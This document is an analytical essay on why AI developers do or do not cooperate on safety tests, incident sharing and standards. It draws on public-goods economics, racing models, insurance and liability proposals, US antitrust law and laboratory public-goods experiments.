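Drafting a standard, like writing a test, is close to a best-shot good. Getting everyone to use the same standard can be fairly easy if each user gains by matching the others. Barrett gives the example of neighbouring countries, which have good reason to drive on the same side of the road even without a treaty. The table that Wulfsohn reproduces from Barrett's later book puts standards for measuring time and for oil tankers in a separate class, coordination, in which enforcement is not a problem once enough countries take part. A common form for reporting incidents probably belongs there too. A rule that makes developers spend months on safety work does not belong there, because a developer can save money by ignoring it.

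Adoption of such burdensome rules is close to a weakest-link good whenever one careless developer can cause the harm, because protection then depends mostly on the least careful developer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one AI developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) similarly models two competing firms, where the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so one racing firm is enough to create it. In that model, faster safety progress makes it easier for the firms to agree to slow down, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race. By analogy, a developer that supplies excellent tests to everybody may make restraint more likely without guaranteeing it.

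Suppose each of six firms has a 10% chance of a serious failure in a given period, and adopting a standard cuts this to 1%. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 47% with no adopters, 29% with three and 6% with six. Three adopters do reduce the danger, so adoption isn't a pure weakest-link good here. It becomes one when the risk is concentrated. If five careful firms each have a 2% chance of failure and a careless one has 40%, the total risk is 46%. Halving the risk at each of the five careful firms lowers the total only to 43%, while cutting the careless firm's risk to 4% lowers it to 13%.

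All of these figures assume that the standard works. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several leading developers have adopted common safety measures, but evidence that these measures work in the long term is limited.

Whether a firm adopts can depend on how many others have. In the example with equal risks, suppose a serious failure at any firm costs every firm 100, through lost customers and harsh new rules, and adoption costs 7. The first adopter cuts the chance of a failure by 5.3 percentage points, which is worth 5.3 to it, less than the cost of adopting, so it would not adopt alone. The gain rises to 7.1 for the fourth adopter and 8.6 for the sixth. With fewer than four adopters, each would save by dropping out, but if four had adopted, they would stay and the other two would join. If three of the firms cared more and would each lose 140 from a failure,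 they would adopt whatever the others did, which would make adoption worthwhile for the fourth firm and then for the last two.

This is the best case for a concerned minority, and it requires the other firms to be almost willing to adopt already. At a cost of 9, none of the less concerned firms would adopt, no matter how many others had. The example leaves out any extra damage a firm suffers from its own failure, which would give the firm another reason to adopt.

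The example suggests that going first is less of a mistake with a standard than with a test. When A commits early to buying tests, its rivals can do less testing themselves. When A adopts a standard early, its adoption doesn't replace theirs and may make theirs more worthwhile. Varian finds that members of a weakest-link group who all choose at once can get stuck at a low level of effort because each is only matching the others. If they choose in turn, they reach the highest level that the least concerned member will accept.

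However, a developer may not know how much safety costs its rivals, so it may not know how careful they will be. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg show that when members of a weakest-link group know only their own costs, even the best outcome they can reach voluntarily is inefficient.

### Keeping non-payers out

Suppose five firms publish all their incidents and a sixth keeps its own secret. The sixth can add its cases to the published ones, which gives it an 80% chance of recognising the failure, while the other five have only a 71% chance. It would gain nothing by contributing. If the five instead share their cases only with firms that contribute, joining raises the sixth firm's chance from 9% to 80%, which gives it a strong reason to contribute.

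The economist James Buchanan developed a theory of such arrangements in 1965. In his model, members of a club share the cost of something they can easily exclude others from using, such as a swimming pool, but it eventually gets crowded as more people join. The club should stop admitting people when the extra crowding outweighs the savings from sharing the cost with one more member. A test method doesn't get crowded, so excluding a firm that could use it is a pure loss. Sensitive incident data is more like the pool, because each new reader raises the chance that details of a weakness will leak to attackers.

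Exclusion would also keep C in the club in the six-firm example. Without exclusion, C does best by leaving A and B and using their tests for free. If they could shut it out, C would net 13 by leaving and buying 2 units for itself, compared with 57 as a member. B would stay too, since it nets 95 inside the club and 40 outside. But D, E and F would each lose the 28 they would have gained from free access to the club's 16 units. The net gain to all six firms would fall from 407 to 322, which is less than the 359 they had when A bought 8 units alone and let everyone use them.

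Open membership would fix this. If D, E and F can each join by paying 5% of the cost, they gain from joining, and the six firms reach their best result of 409. The harm comes from entry conditions that smaller or less concerned firms can't or won't meet, such as the three years of funding the Frontier Model Forum requires.

The threat of exclusion may also not be credible. If an accident at D would hurt A, A wants D to have the tests even if D hasn't paid for them. Barrett sees the same problem in treaties, where harsher punishments are less credible because they do more harm to the countries that impose them.

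### Why somebody has to start

Testing in the six-firm example had diminishing, or decelerating, returns. Oliver and colleagues contrast decelerating returns with accelerating returns, where the first contributions achieve almost nothing until others follow. In their example, a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes is certain to save its school if it spends $100,000 on a lawyer. With sharply decelerating returns, the first $10,000 might give a 90% chance of success, and any owner with more than $11,111 at stake would gain by paying it alone. With accelerating returns, the first $10,000 might raise the chance by 1.6 percentage points, and an owner would need more than $641,000 at stake to gain by paying it alone.

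In the accelerating case, a neighbourhood of equally concerned owners contributes nothing, even if they stand to lose $20 million between them. An owner with an unusually large stake can start the contributions, because each one makes the next more worthwhile. A rich owner who is moderately concerned may be able to get past the unproductive early stage when a more worried but poorer one can't. The other solution is an all-or-nothing agreement, which refunds everyone unless all pay. If the agreement covers the full $100,000, an owner whose share is $10,000 needs only slightly more than that at stake for joining to be worthwhile.

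A pool of incident data has accelerating returns at first. In the table, the second and third firms each add about twice as much as the first. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which ranks information and incident sharing second in importance on its agenda, notes that sharing needs organisational, legal and technical groundwork. The founders of a real pool would have to do this work before they learned anything from one another, so the pool would start even more slowly than the one in the table. Returns begin to fall after the third firm, so a pool that needed very committed founders may later have trouble persuading the remaining firms that it needs them.

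Tests that need a simulated network also have high start-up costs. With the costly standard in the earlier example, each firm that adopts adds more benefit than the one before, so the last to adopt makes the most difference.

### A prediction for each good

One or two strongly concerned developers should be enough to supply test methods. If so, a few companies will have paid for most of the published methods, which will mainly cover the dangers that worry those companies, and many other firms will use them for free. Those other firms will run the tests much less consistently than they praise them. Evidence that broad groups of mildly concerned firms had produced most of the good methods would count against this prediction.

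A single keen developer should achieve much less with incident data, because it can publish only its own failures. A few committed firms should be able to start and maintain a private pool if they share detailed reports only with contributors and give outsiders much less. The theory would be wrong about incident data if many developers were regularly publishing detailed accounts of near misses without a legal duty or some private reward.

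A few concerned developers should be able to write standards and agree on formats. But costly rules should spread only to firms that were already close to willing, and not to those that would save the most by ignoring them, unless governments, customers or insurers penalize refusal. Concern spread across many voters may therefore do more for standards than for tests, because voters won't build a test themselves but can elect a government that requires every developer to run one. The clearest evidence against this prediction would be careless developers adopting costly rules without such pressure.

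## Theory and law: why competitors hold back

These predictions treat developers as fellow users of a shared good. Developers are also rivals, so a company that pays for a safety test may help a competitor take its customers. Members of a trade union or a military alliance seldom worry about this.

### When a contribution helps a rival

Suppose developer A can build a safety test at a cost of 10. The test is worth 14 to A and would be worth 8 to its rival, B. A can build nothing, build the test and keep it private, or build and publish it. The table shows A's payoff from each choice, and each row adds a complication to the row above.

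| Situation | Build nothing | Build and keep private | Build and publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B don't compete | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B's safer product takes business worth 3 from A | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Publishing also brings A blame that costs it 2 | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| Publishing also saves A 6 by preventing accidents at B | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Without competition, A has no reason to withhold the test. If B's gain takes some business from A, A still builds the test because Olson's condition holds (14 is more than 10), but it does better by keeping the test to itself. B then loses a benefit of 8. So competition can make a keen developer much less willing to share safety work, even though it is just as willing to pay for it.

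Fear of blame discourages developers from sharing incident data more than from sharing tests, because an incident report is an admission that customers, regulators and opposing lawyers can all use, while a published test reveals little about its publisher's failings. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft House bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Such a law would give developers more reason to avoid accidents, but it would also discourage them from reporting accidents unless it protected what they disclosed.

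### Two models of sharing security information

Economists studied a similar problem when the US government began urging companies to share information about computer security. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn modelled firms that each choose how much to spend on security and can learn from what the others spend. When firms share, each spends less because the others' knowledge replaces some of its own work. Overall security may rise or fall, but each firm can reach its old level for less money. However, each firm does better by withholding its own information while using the others', so sharing breaks down unless something rewards it.

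For example, suppose two firms would each spend 10 units on security alone, and each unit one firm spends is worth half a unit to the other if shared. If both share, each can cut its spending to 6.7 and be as secure as before for a third less. If one firm then stops sharing but still receives its partner's information, the partner must spend 10 again, while the firm that withholds needs to spend only 5. That firm gains by withholding even though sharing costs nothing and the two firms don't compete for customers.

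Gal-Or and Ghose added competition in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005) and reached a more hopeful result. In their model, two firms sell similar products and choose how much to invest in security and how much to share before they set prices. Sharing makes both products more attractive to customers, which reduces the pressure on the firms to undercut each other, though leaked information can hurt the firm that provided it. They found that sharing and investment in security reinforce each other, and that sharing is worth more to larger firms and to firms whose products are closer substitutes.

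This contradicts the second row of the table, where B's improvement takes business from A. Which better describes AI depends on whether buyers notice safety and respond by buying more AI from every developer. They may well notice if a model leaks their data, but they are much less likely to notice a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. Part of the gain in Gal-Or and Ghose's model also comes from higher prices, which antitrust authorities suspect when competitors cooperate.

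### A race to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a more extreme form of competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

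If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice of safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team can win only by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to undercut it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. Halving the lead or doubling the enmity raises that chance to 75%.

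Armstrong and his co-authors also found that adding teams can increase the danger. More surprisingly, they found that teams take more risk the more they know about one another's capabilities and their own.

Sharing safety work could therefore reduce the danger or increase it. A published method that lets a team be careful without losing as much speed should reduce it. But if exchanging safety findings also helps the second team catch up, the leader has a smaller lead and less room for caution. Sharing test results might have a similar effect if they reveal how close the rivals are. I would not put much weight on the model's exact numbers, since it has a single finish line and leaves out customers, regulators and early accidents that might slow a careless team.

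### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when a company would be careful without knowing whether its rival would be. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Let *p* be the probability that the company gives to its rival's being careful. The company gets *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless and *d* if both are careless. Being careful is then rational if

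*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Five factors help cooperation, one for each term: high trust (a larger *p*), shared upside (a larger *a*), low exposure (a larger *b*, so that a developer loses less by being careful alone), low advantage (a smaller *c*) and shared downside (a smaller *d*).

Suppose *a* is 10, *b* is 2, *c* is 12 and *d* is 5. The company then does better by being careless even if it is certain that its rival will be careful, so trust can't help until carelessness becomes less profitable. If some customers leave a careless company when a careful one is available, *c* might fall to 8, and the company will be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to be careful too. If the careful company also gains those customers, raising *b* to 4, the threshold falls to one third.

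Trust among the leading companies seems to have improved in 2026. OpenAI's head of global affairs said at a briefing in Washington that its safety partnerships with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been active for several weeks, though this is one company's account (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). A coalition complained to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether AI companies keep their own safety commitments, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Rivals have much the same difficulty, so the first suspicion of cheating may end their trust.

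AI companies benefit most clearly from working together when the goal is to stop the distillation of American models. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites testimony by the Frontier Model Forum's director, Chris Meserole, that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. The evidence needed to stop it is scattered across many companies, and they all have a commercial reason to pool it. They have no such obvious commercial reason to share information about near misses inside their own laboratories.

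The risk of falling behind competitors is a serious obstacle to restraint. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes a July statement by senior employees of several leading labs about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Publishing incidents probably hurts a company's competitive position less than delaying a model does, but more than publishing a test does.

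A developer also still gains a large advantage by being less careful than its competitors. Askell and colleagues think drug companies most plausibly avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers already make carelessness expensive. AI law was moving that way in September, when Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described senators debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. But the duty is only a proposal, so it doesn't yet make carelessness expensive for AI developers.

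The shared downside is easier to see now than in 2019. ARI's coalition used that summer's incidents to argue for binding rules on advanced AI in general, so developers with no part in the incidents could face the same rules as those responsible.

Askell and colleagues meant their analysis to be pessimistic. They assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and mostly treated companies as caring only about profit, though they didn't believe this. Like Hardin, they expected repeated dealings to make cooperation easier.

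### Who punishes the careless?

Firms can also leave it to others to punish free riders. Suppose one of six firms stops contributing to a shared pool of tests. Any of the other five could bring it back by cutting off some joint business with it, but would lose 4 by doing so. The firm's return would be worth 3 to each of the five, or 15 in total. The firm that acted would still end up 1 worse off, so each would prefer that another did it. Enforcement is itself a shared good, and leaving it to others is called second-order free riding.

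The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn's *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem* (1989) separates what people want to do themselves from what they want others to do. Somebody who doesn't want to contribute may still gain by making others contribute, which Heckathorn called hypocritical cooperation. This makes enforcement a little less hopeless than it first appears, because supporting a rule can be easier than following it. A developer might lobby for compulsory testing while doing little testing of its own. The lobbying could still be sincere, since being the only careful firm is often the worst position in the payoffs above.

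Companies can hire an inspector to handle enforcement, but they then have to keep paying it and accept embarrassing findings. A government can fund the inspector through taxes. Developers also risk breaking the law if they jointly punish a rival, because an agreement among competitors not to deal with another firm may be an illegal boycott.

### When one firm's accident hurts everyone

In the last row of the first table, A publishes because an accident at B would hurt A too. This effect can be strong, as it was for nuclear firms, which shared a reputation. But B's accident could also help A if customers blame B and move to a company they consider safer. So this incentive depends largely on whether the public blames one developer or AI in general.

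Some legal scholars would have developers share losses explicitly, through insurance, instead of relying on public opinion. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so once a catastrophe would bankrupt it, a larger one costs it nothing extra. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes that the law require developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, preferably through a mutual insurer that they own jointly. It would rule out "pure captives", insurers owned by a single company, which is then insuring itself. A mutual insurer could inspect its members, charge careless ones more and pay for safety research. Members' premiums would fund enforcement, which deals with much of the second-order problem.

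Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes instead that other developers pay the damages that the responsible firm can't. Suppose an accident causes harm of 600, the responsible firm can pay 100, and five others must pay 100 each. If giving the firm a test that costs 10 cuts the chance of that accident from 10% to 5%, each of the others saves 5 on average, or 25 in total. Providing the test is therefore worthwhile for the five as a group, but not for any one of them paying alone.

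Both schemes have drawbacks. Insurance can make companies less careful, and some insurers have underpriced risks to win business or settled for superficial checks. The insurance proposal comes from an employee of an AI insurance company, although the company didn't fund the research. Shared liability makes careful firms pay for harm they may have been unable to prevent. A mutual insurer run by the leading developers could use its terms to keep out a new competitor, unless a regulator watched it closely.

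### What antitrust law allows

AI companies also cite US competition law as a reason for holding back. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, that is, without a detailed inquiry. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring cases.

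Felstead thinks that joint testing and incident sharing are unlikely to raise serious concerns. The main danger is that companies will reveal other information, such as prices, customers or release dates. Testing a rival's unreleased model is riskier than testing a public one because it may show what the rival is about to sell. Incident reports can usually leave such details out.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives some antitrust protection to the work of standards bodies and to joint research under a contract. Courts must judge both under the rule of reason, and participants who notify the government can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses instead of the usual triple amount. But a contract takes too long to negotiate when an engineer has just found a flaw that may affect a competitor's model.

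Agreements to pause are the hardest to defend. Felstead considers four versions of a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which developers would stop certain work when a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities:

- Each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. There is no agreement, so the legal risk is small. Anthropic's six-week delay seems to belong here.
- Developers sign a contract with one another to pause. This looks like an agreement to restrict output, and courts could condemn it outright.
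- Each developer signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause if any developer's model fails. The effect is similar, although independent and objective testing would help the companies argue for the rule of reason.
- A law requires the pause. Complying with it doesn't violate antitrust law.

Even OpenAI's charter could create legal problems. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing unilaterally, but arranging the assistance might create an illegal agreement.

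A good safety argument may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that they had to ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous work. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) said the decision arguably prevents agencies from weighing other social benefits against lost competition. This is a problem for a pause, but much less so for a published test, which needn't restrict what anyone sells.

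### Guidance that disappeared

From 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines on how they would judge collaborations among competitors. According to Felstead, these included "safety zones" for agreements among firms with a combined market share of 20% or less, and for joint research if at least three independent efforts could take its place. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), they claimed that the guidelines no longer gave the public reliable guidance.

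DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) reports that the two agencies asked the public on 23 February 2026 what new guidelines should contain. In its published comments, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) proposed restoring the 20% safe harbour and adding one of 25% for joint research. Neither is likely to help the largest AI developers, because their combined market share would probably be too high. A market-share limit is meant to exclude collaborations among a few large companies, but in theory those companies are the likely suppliers of a shared good.

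Cybersecurity is a closer precedent. In 2014, the US antitrust agencies found that lawyers were warning companies against sharing information about cyber threats, and announced that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing. The statement didn't bind private plaintiffs. In 2015, Congress exempted the exchange of cyber threat information from antitrust law, and Felstead favours a similar exemption for AI risks. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to sue over a plan. But the answer can take months, and the department may decline to give one.

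### A bill and a lawsuit

In July 2026, members of both parties introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which follows the 2015 model but goes further. It would let companies exchange information and assistance on six kinds of serious AI risk, including theft by hostile states, help with weapons and loss of control over an AI system. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, if they first told the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

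The bill has several safeguards. Companies relying on the exemption would have to prove they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for a security purpose. Those receiving information would need internal controls on its use. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the risks overall. But companies would only have to notify the department of a planned delay, without waiting for approval, and the public would have no right to see the notice.

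The bill's treatment of boycotts may matter most for shared safety goods. Its exemption for exchanging information would not permit boycotts. A club that gives incident data only to contributors might therefore be unsure whether it could legally shut out a competitor, even though exclusion is one of the best ways to keep members contributing. Objective entry terms that any developer could meet would reduce the legal risk. The bill also doesn't mention standards.

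Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. According to Huamani, they claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Their evidence includes Amodei's September essay and the approving replies that the heads of the other three companies or their AI divisions posted the same day. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint that appears to rest on public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

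According to Felstead, a plaintiff has to show an agreement, and public approval of an essay is not obviously one. Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that no court had certified the case as a class action by 3 October. However, even a weak case may make company lawyers more cautious, and guidance from federal agencies could not have prevented this one.

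Just Security calls fear of antitrust law a central obstacle to joint safety work, though its contributors developed an earlier version of the bill and support the current one. Their best evidence is again Meserole's testimony to Congress that the Forum's members had cautiously discussed how to identify distillation but, because of antitrust concerns, not how to counter it. All of the members would profit from stopping distillation, so rivalry is a poor explanation for their silence, and the legal explanation is more believable. That explanation is less convincing for incident reports, which companies have other reasons to keep quiet. Miller also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

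Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an exemption but wanted official guidance. That seems about right for testing and incident data, where the law probably allows cooperation and the problem is uncertainty. Guidance wouldn't be enough for an agreed pause, which needs a statute or a government order.

### Standards that raise rivals' costs

Rivalry and law may prevent useful cooperation, but leading companies may also cooperate too eagerly, on rules that hurt their smaller competitors. Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a dominant firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its rivals' costs more, because the rivals then sell less or charge more.

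Suppose a standard adds $1 to a large developer's cost per unit and $5 to a small one's. If the small developer cuts back and the market price rises by $2, the large developer gains $1 on every unit it still sells, paid for by customers. Unlike a price war, this doesn't require the large developer to lose money first. Testing costs can easily weigh more heavily on small developers in this way. A $20 million programme is 0.2% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion and half of revenue for one with sales of $40 million.

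Suspicion of this kind was widespread in 2026. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek regulation and antitrust exemptions together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was speaking personally and named no company. The administration was even blunter, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse. Critics have also accused the planned standards body of shutting out competitors. One of the Chamber's experts said that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

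A company's motives for backing a standard are hard to prove, but some features of the standard are easier to check. A company that wants its rivals to be safer has good reason to publish its tests, tools and examples, because this makes compliance cheaper for them, while one that wants to burden its rivals would rather keep these to itself. A genuine safety rule should also name the danger it reduces, apply to models based on what they can do rather than who built them, and allow other methods that work equally well. It is a good sign if the rule adds to its sponsors' own costs, and a bad sign if they alone decide who has passed.

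A standard can fail some of these checks and still make people safer, and a sponsor may care about both safety and market share. Small firms also can't avoid some testing costs. If two companies build models that can break into a hospital's network, both models need a thorough test, whatever the size of the company. Exempting the smaller company would protect competition but put the hospital at greater risk. If the test is worth having, it would be better for larger developers or the government to subsidise it for small firms or provide it free.

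## Laboratory experiments with unequal stakes

Outsiders can rarely tell why a company pays for safety work. Experimenters avoid this problem by setting how much a shared good is worth to each person and recording what each one pays. They also usually leave out the rivalry and legal risk that make AI developers hold back, so they test Olson's theory in its simplest form.

### How the game works

In the public goods game, each player receives some tokens and divides them between a private account, which pays only that player, and a group account, which pays every member whether or not they contributed. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, write a player's payoff in one round as

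(*z* − *b*) + *α* × *B*

where *z* is the number of tokens the player receives, *b* is the number it gives, *B* is the total that all players give, and *α* is what the player gets back for each token in the group account. If *α* is less than 1, a player loses by giving. If *α* times the number of players is more than 1, the group gains.

Suppose three players have 20 tokens each and *α* is 0.5. If nobody gives anything, each ends the round with 20. If all three give everything, the group account holds 60 and each ends with 30. If two give everything and the third gives nothing, the third ends with 40 and the other two with 20 each. A player makes more money by keeping its tokens, whatever the others do.

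Groups usually play ten rounds with the same members. If players cared only about money and knew this about one another, they would give nothing, even in the first round. Nobody would give in the last round, because giving then can't influence anyone's later behaviour. That removes the reason to give in the ninth round, and so on back to the first. Real players in small groups typically begin by giving 30–50% of their tokens and then give less each round.

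### Group size or individual return?

Marwell and Ames (1981), in *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?*, describe twelve experiments, the first of which they published in 1979. In the basic version, 32 high-school students each had 225 tokens to divide between a private account and a group account, and each believed that the group had 80 members. A token in the private account paid the student one cent. A token in the group account paid the group about 2.2 cents, of which the student who gave it got less than three hundredths of a cent. Five of the six experts who made predictions said that theory implied little or no giving, but the students gave 42% of their tokens to the group account.

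In other groups of 80, some members had more than twice the stake of the rest, but this made little consistent difference to contributions. Even these members got back only a small fraction of what they gave. In groups of four, some members met Olson's condition, meaning they had enough at stake to profit by providing the good alone. They gave 87% of their tokens, while the others gave 60%. They weren't simply following their own interest, though, because the group account paid almost nothing until contributions passed a threshold, and many players didn't have enough tokens to reach it by themselves.

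Group size and the return to each member often change together. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, separated their effects by comparing groups of 4 and 10 at returns (*α*) of 0.30 and 0.75. Players gave more at the higher return. At the same return, groups of 10 gave at least as large a share as groups of 4, but groups of 10 with the lower return gave less than groups of 4 with the higher one.

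*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100, in 87 experiments with 1,908 students. At a return of 0.30, the larger groups gave a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 or 10, and at 0.75 group size made no clear difference. Most of the students played over several days for extra course credit, and the software counted anyone who missed a round as giving nothing. In later rounds, 35–45% of the decisions in groups of 100 were missing, so the students who took part must have given roughly half their tokens or more. Giving was even higher in three experiments with groups of 40 playing for cash.

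One likely reason is that at a fixed individual return, a larger group has more to gain from cooperating. If everyone gives their full 50 cents at a return of 0.30, each member of a group of four gets back 60 cents, while each member of a group of 100 gets back $15. A published safety test can work in the same way. But where a developer's stake depends on its market share, a larger group lowers the individual return, and giving will then fall, according to both Olson and these experiments.

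But a return of 0.30 is very high for a group of 100. Weimann and colleagues tested returns closer to those Olson had in mind by connecting four German laboratories over the internet. The 2,840 participants included those in a comparison treatment, which showed no significant difference from connecting the laboratories.

| Players | Return to each player per euro given | Value to the whole group per euro given | Share given in round 1 | Share given in round 10 | Share given over all rounds |
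|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | €0.25 | €2.00 | 42% | 13% | 27% |
| 60 | €0.02 | €1.20 | 26% | 3% | 11% |
| 60 | €0.04 | €2.40 | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| 100 | €0.02 | €2.00 | 32% | 4% | 13% |
| 100 | €0.04 | €4.00 | 39% | 8% | 23% |

Weimann and colleagues conclude that large groups can provide public goods much better than Olson expected. They point out that groups of 100 with a return of 0.04 did not give significantly less than groups of 8 with a return of 0.25. However, each euro given was worth €4 in total to a group of 100 and only €2 to a group of 8. When a euro was worth €2 in total in both cases, the groups of 8 gave about twice as large a share as the groups of 100, and about three times as large a share in the last round. So Olson was wrong that members with tiny stakes give nothing, but they gave much less than members with larger stakes, and most of their giving disappeared within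 ten rounds.

These studies also provide little evidence on whether seven developers would cooperate less than four. But many experiments with two to seven players have found less cooperation in the larger groups.

### When one member gains by paying alone

The players in those large groups all had equal stakes. In *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, Reuben and Riedl (2007) compared ordinary groups with ones containing an intense demander. Each group had three people, who played ten rounds with 20 tokens each per round. In an ordinary group, every member got back 0.5 for each token in the group account. In a privileged group, one member, chosen at random, got back 1.5 and so gained from every token they gave, while the other two still got back 0.5.

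Half of the treatments added a punishment stage of the kind that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter introduced in 2000. After seeing what everyone had given, a player could spend one token to take three from another player. A purely selfish player would never do this, but in experiments people do pay to punish free riders, and contributions stay high as a result. The 81 participants in Amsterdam produced these averages per round:

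| | Ordinary, no punishment | Ordinary, punishment | Privileged, no punishment | Privileged, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens the group gave, out of 60 | 12.6 | 47.2 | 26.0 | 37.1 |
| Tokens each low-benefit member gave | 4.2 | 15.7 | 4.5 | 9.3 |
| Tokens the high-benefit member gave | – | – | 17.0 | 18.4 |
| Earnings of each low-benefit member | 22.1 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 24.2 |
| Earnings of the high-benefit member | – | – | 42.0 | 52.4 |

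Without punishment, the results largely fit Olson's theory. The privileged groups gave twice as much as the ordinary ones, and almost all of the difference came from the high-benefit member. The other two gave about as much as members of ordinary groups but earned more. By the last round, the average privileged group gave 20.4 tokens, roughly what one member could give alone.

The high-benefit members gave only 85% of their tokens, very close to Marwell and Ames's 87%, although every token they kept lowered their own earnings. They tended to give less after the other two had given little, apparently to punish them, but this didn't get the others to give more. The theory that B can safely wait for A to make up the shortfall therefore doesn't always hold, because some high-benefit members will reduce their own earnings to show that they resent it.

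When members could punish each other, ordinary groups nearly quadrupled their contributions, while privileged groups raised theirs by less than half. All three members gave everything in 36% of rounds in ordinary groups but only 7% in privileged ones. High-benefit members did punish others, but their punishment had little to do with how much the others had given. After being punished, members who had given nothing raised their contributions about half as much in privileged groups as in ordinary ones. At first, low-benefit members seemed to punish the high-benefit member just for having the better return.

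Punishment therefore mostly helped the player who had the most to gain. The high-benefit member's average earnings rose by about 10 tokens a round, though only marginally significantly, while each of the others earned about 4 fewer. Reuben and Riedl suggest that people give in to punishment only when they think they deserve it, and that a low-benefit member may not feel obliged to pay for something that mainly benefits somebody else.

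The payoffs offer a simpler explanation. If the high-benefit member gives all 20 tokens and the others give nothing, all three end the round with 30. If all three give everything, the high-benefit member gets 90 and the others still get 30 each. The low-benefit members therefore had nothing to gain from contributing, even if both did. But in the six-firm example, the less concerned firms do gain from sharing the cost of additional tests, as long as A keeps paying for the first 8 units. They might be more willing than the Amsterdam players to accept pressure to contribute.

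The sample was also small, with six to eight groups in each treatment. With punishment, the difference in total giving between ordinary and privileged groups was not statistically significant, but the difference between their low-benefit members was. Privileged groups gave no more than ordinary groups once punishment was possible, even though the comparison, if anything, favoured them. Each token given was worth 2.5 tokens to all the members of a privileged group together, compared with 1.5 in an ordinary group.

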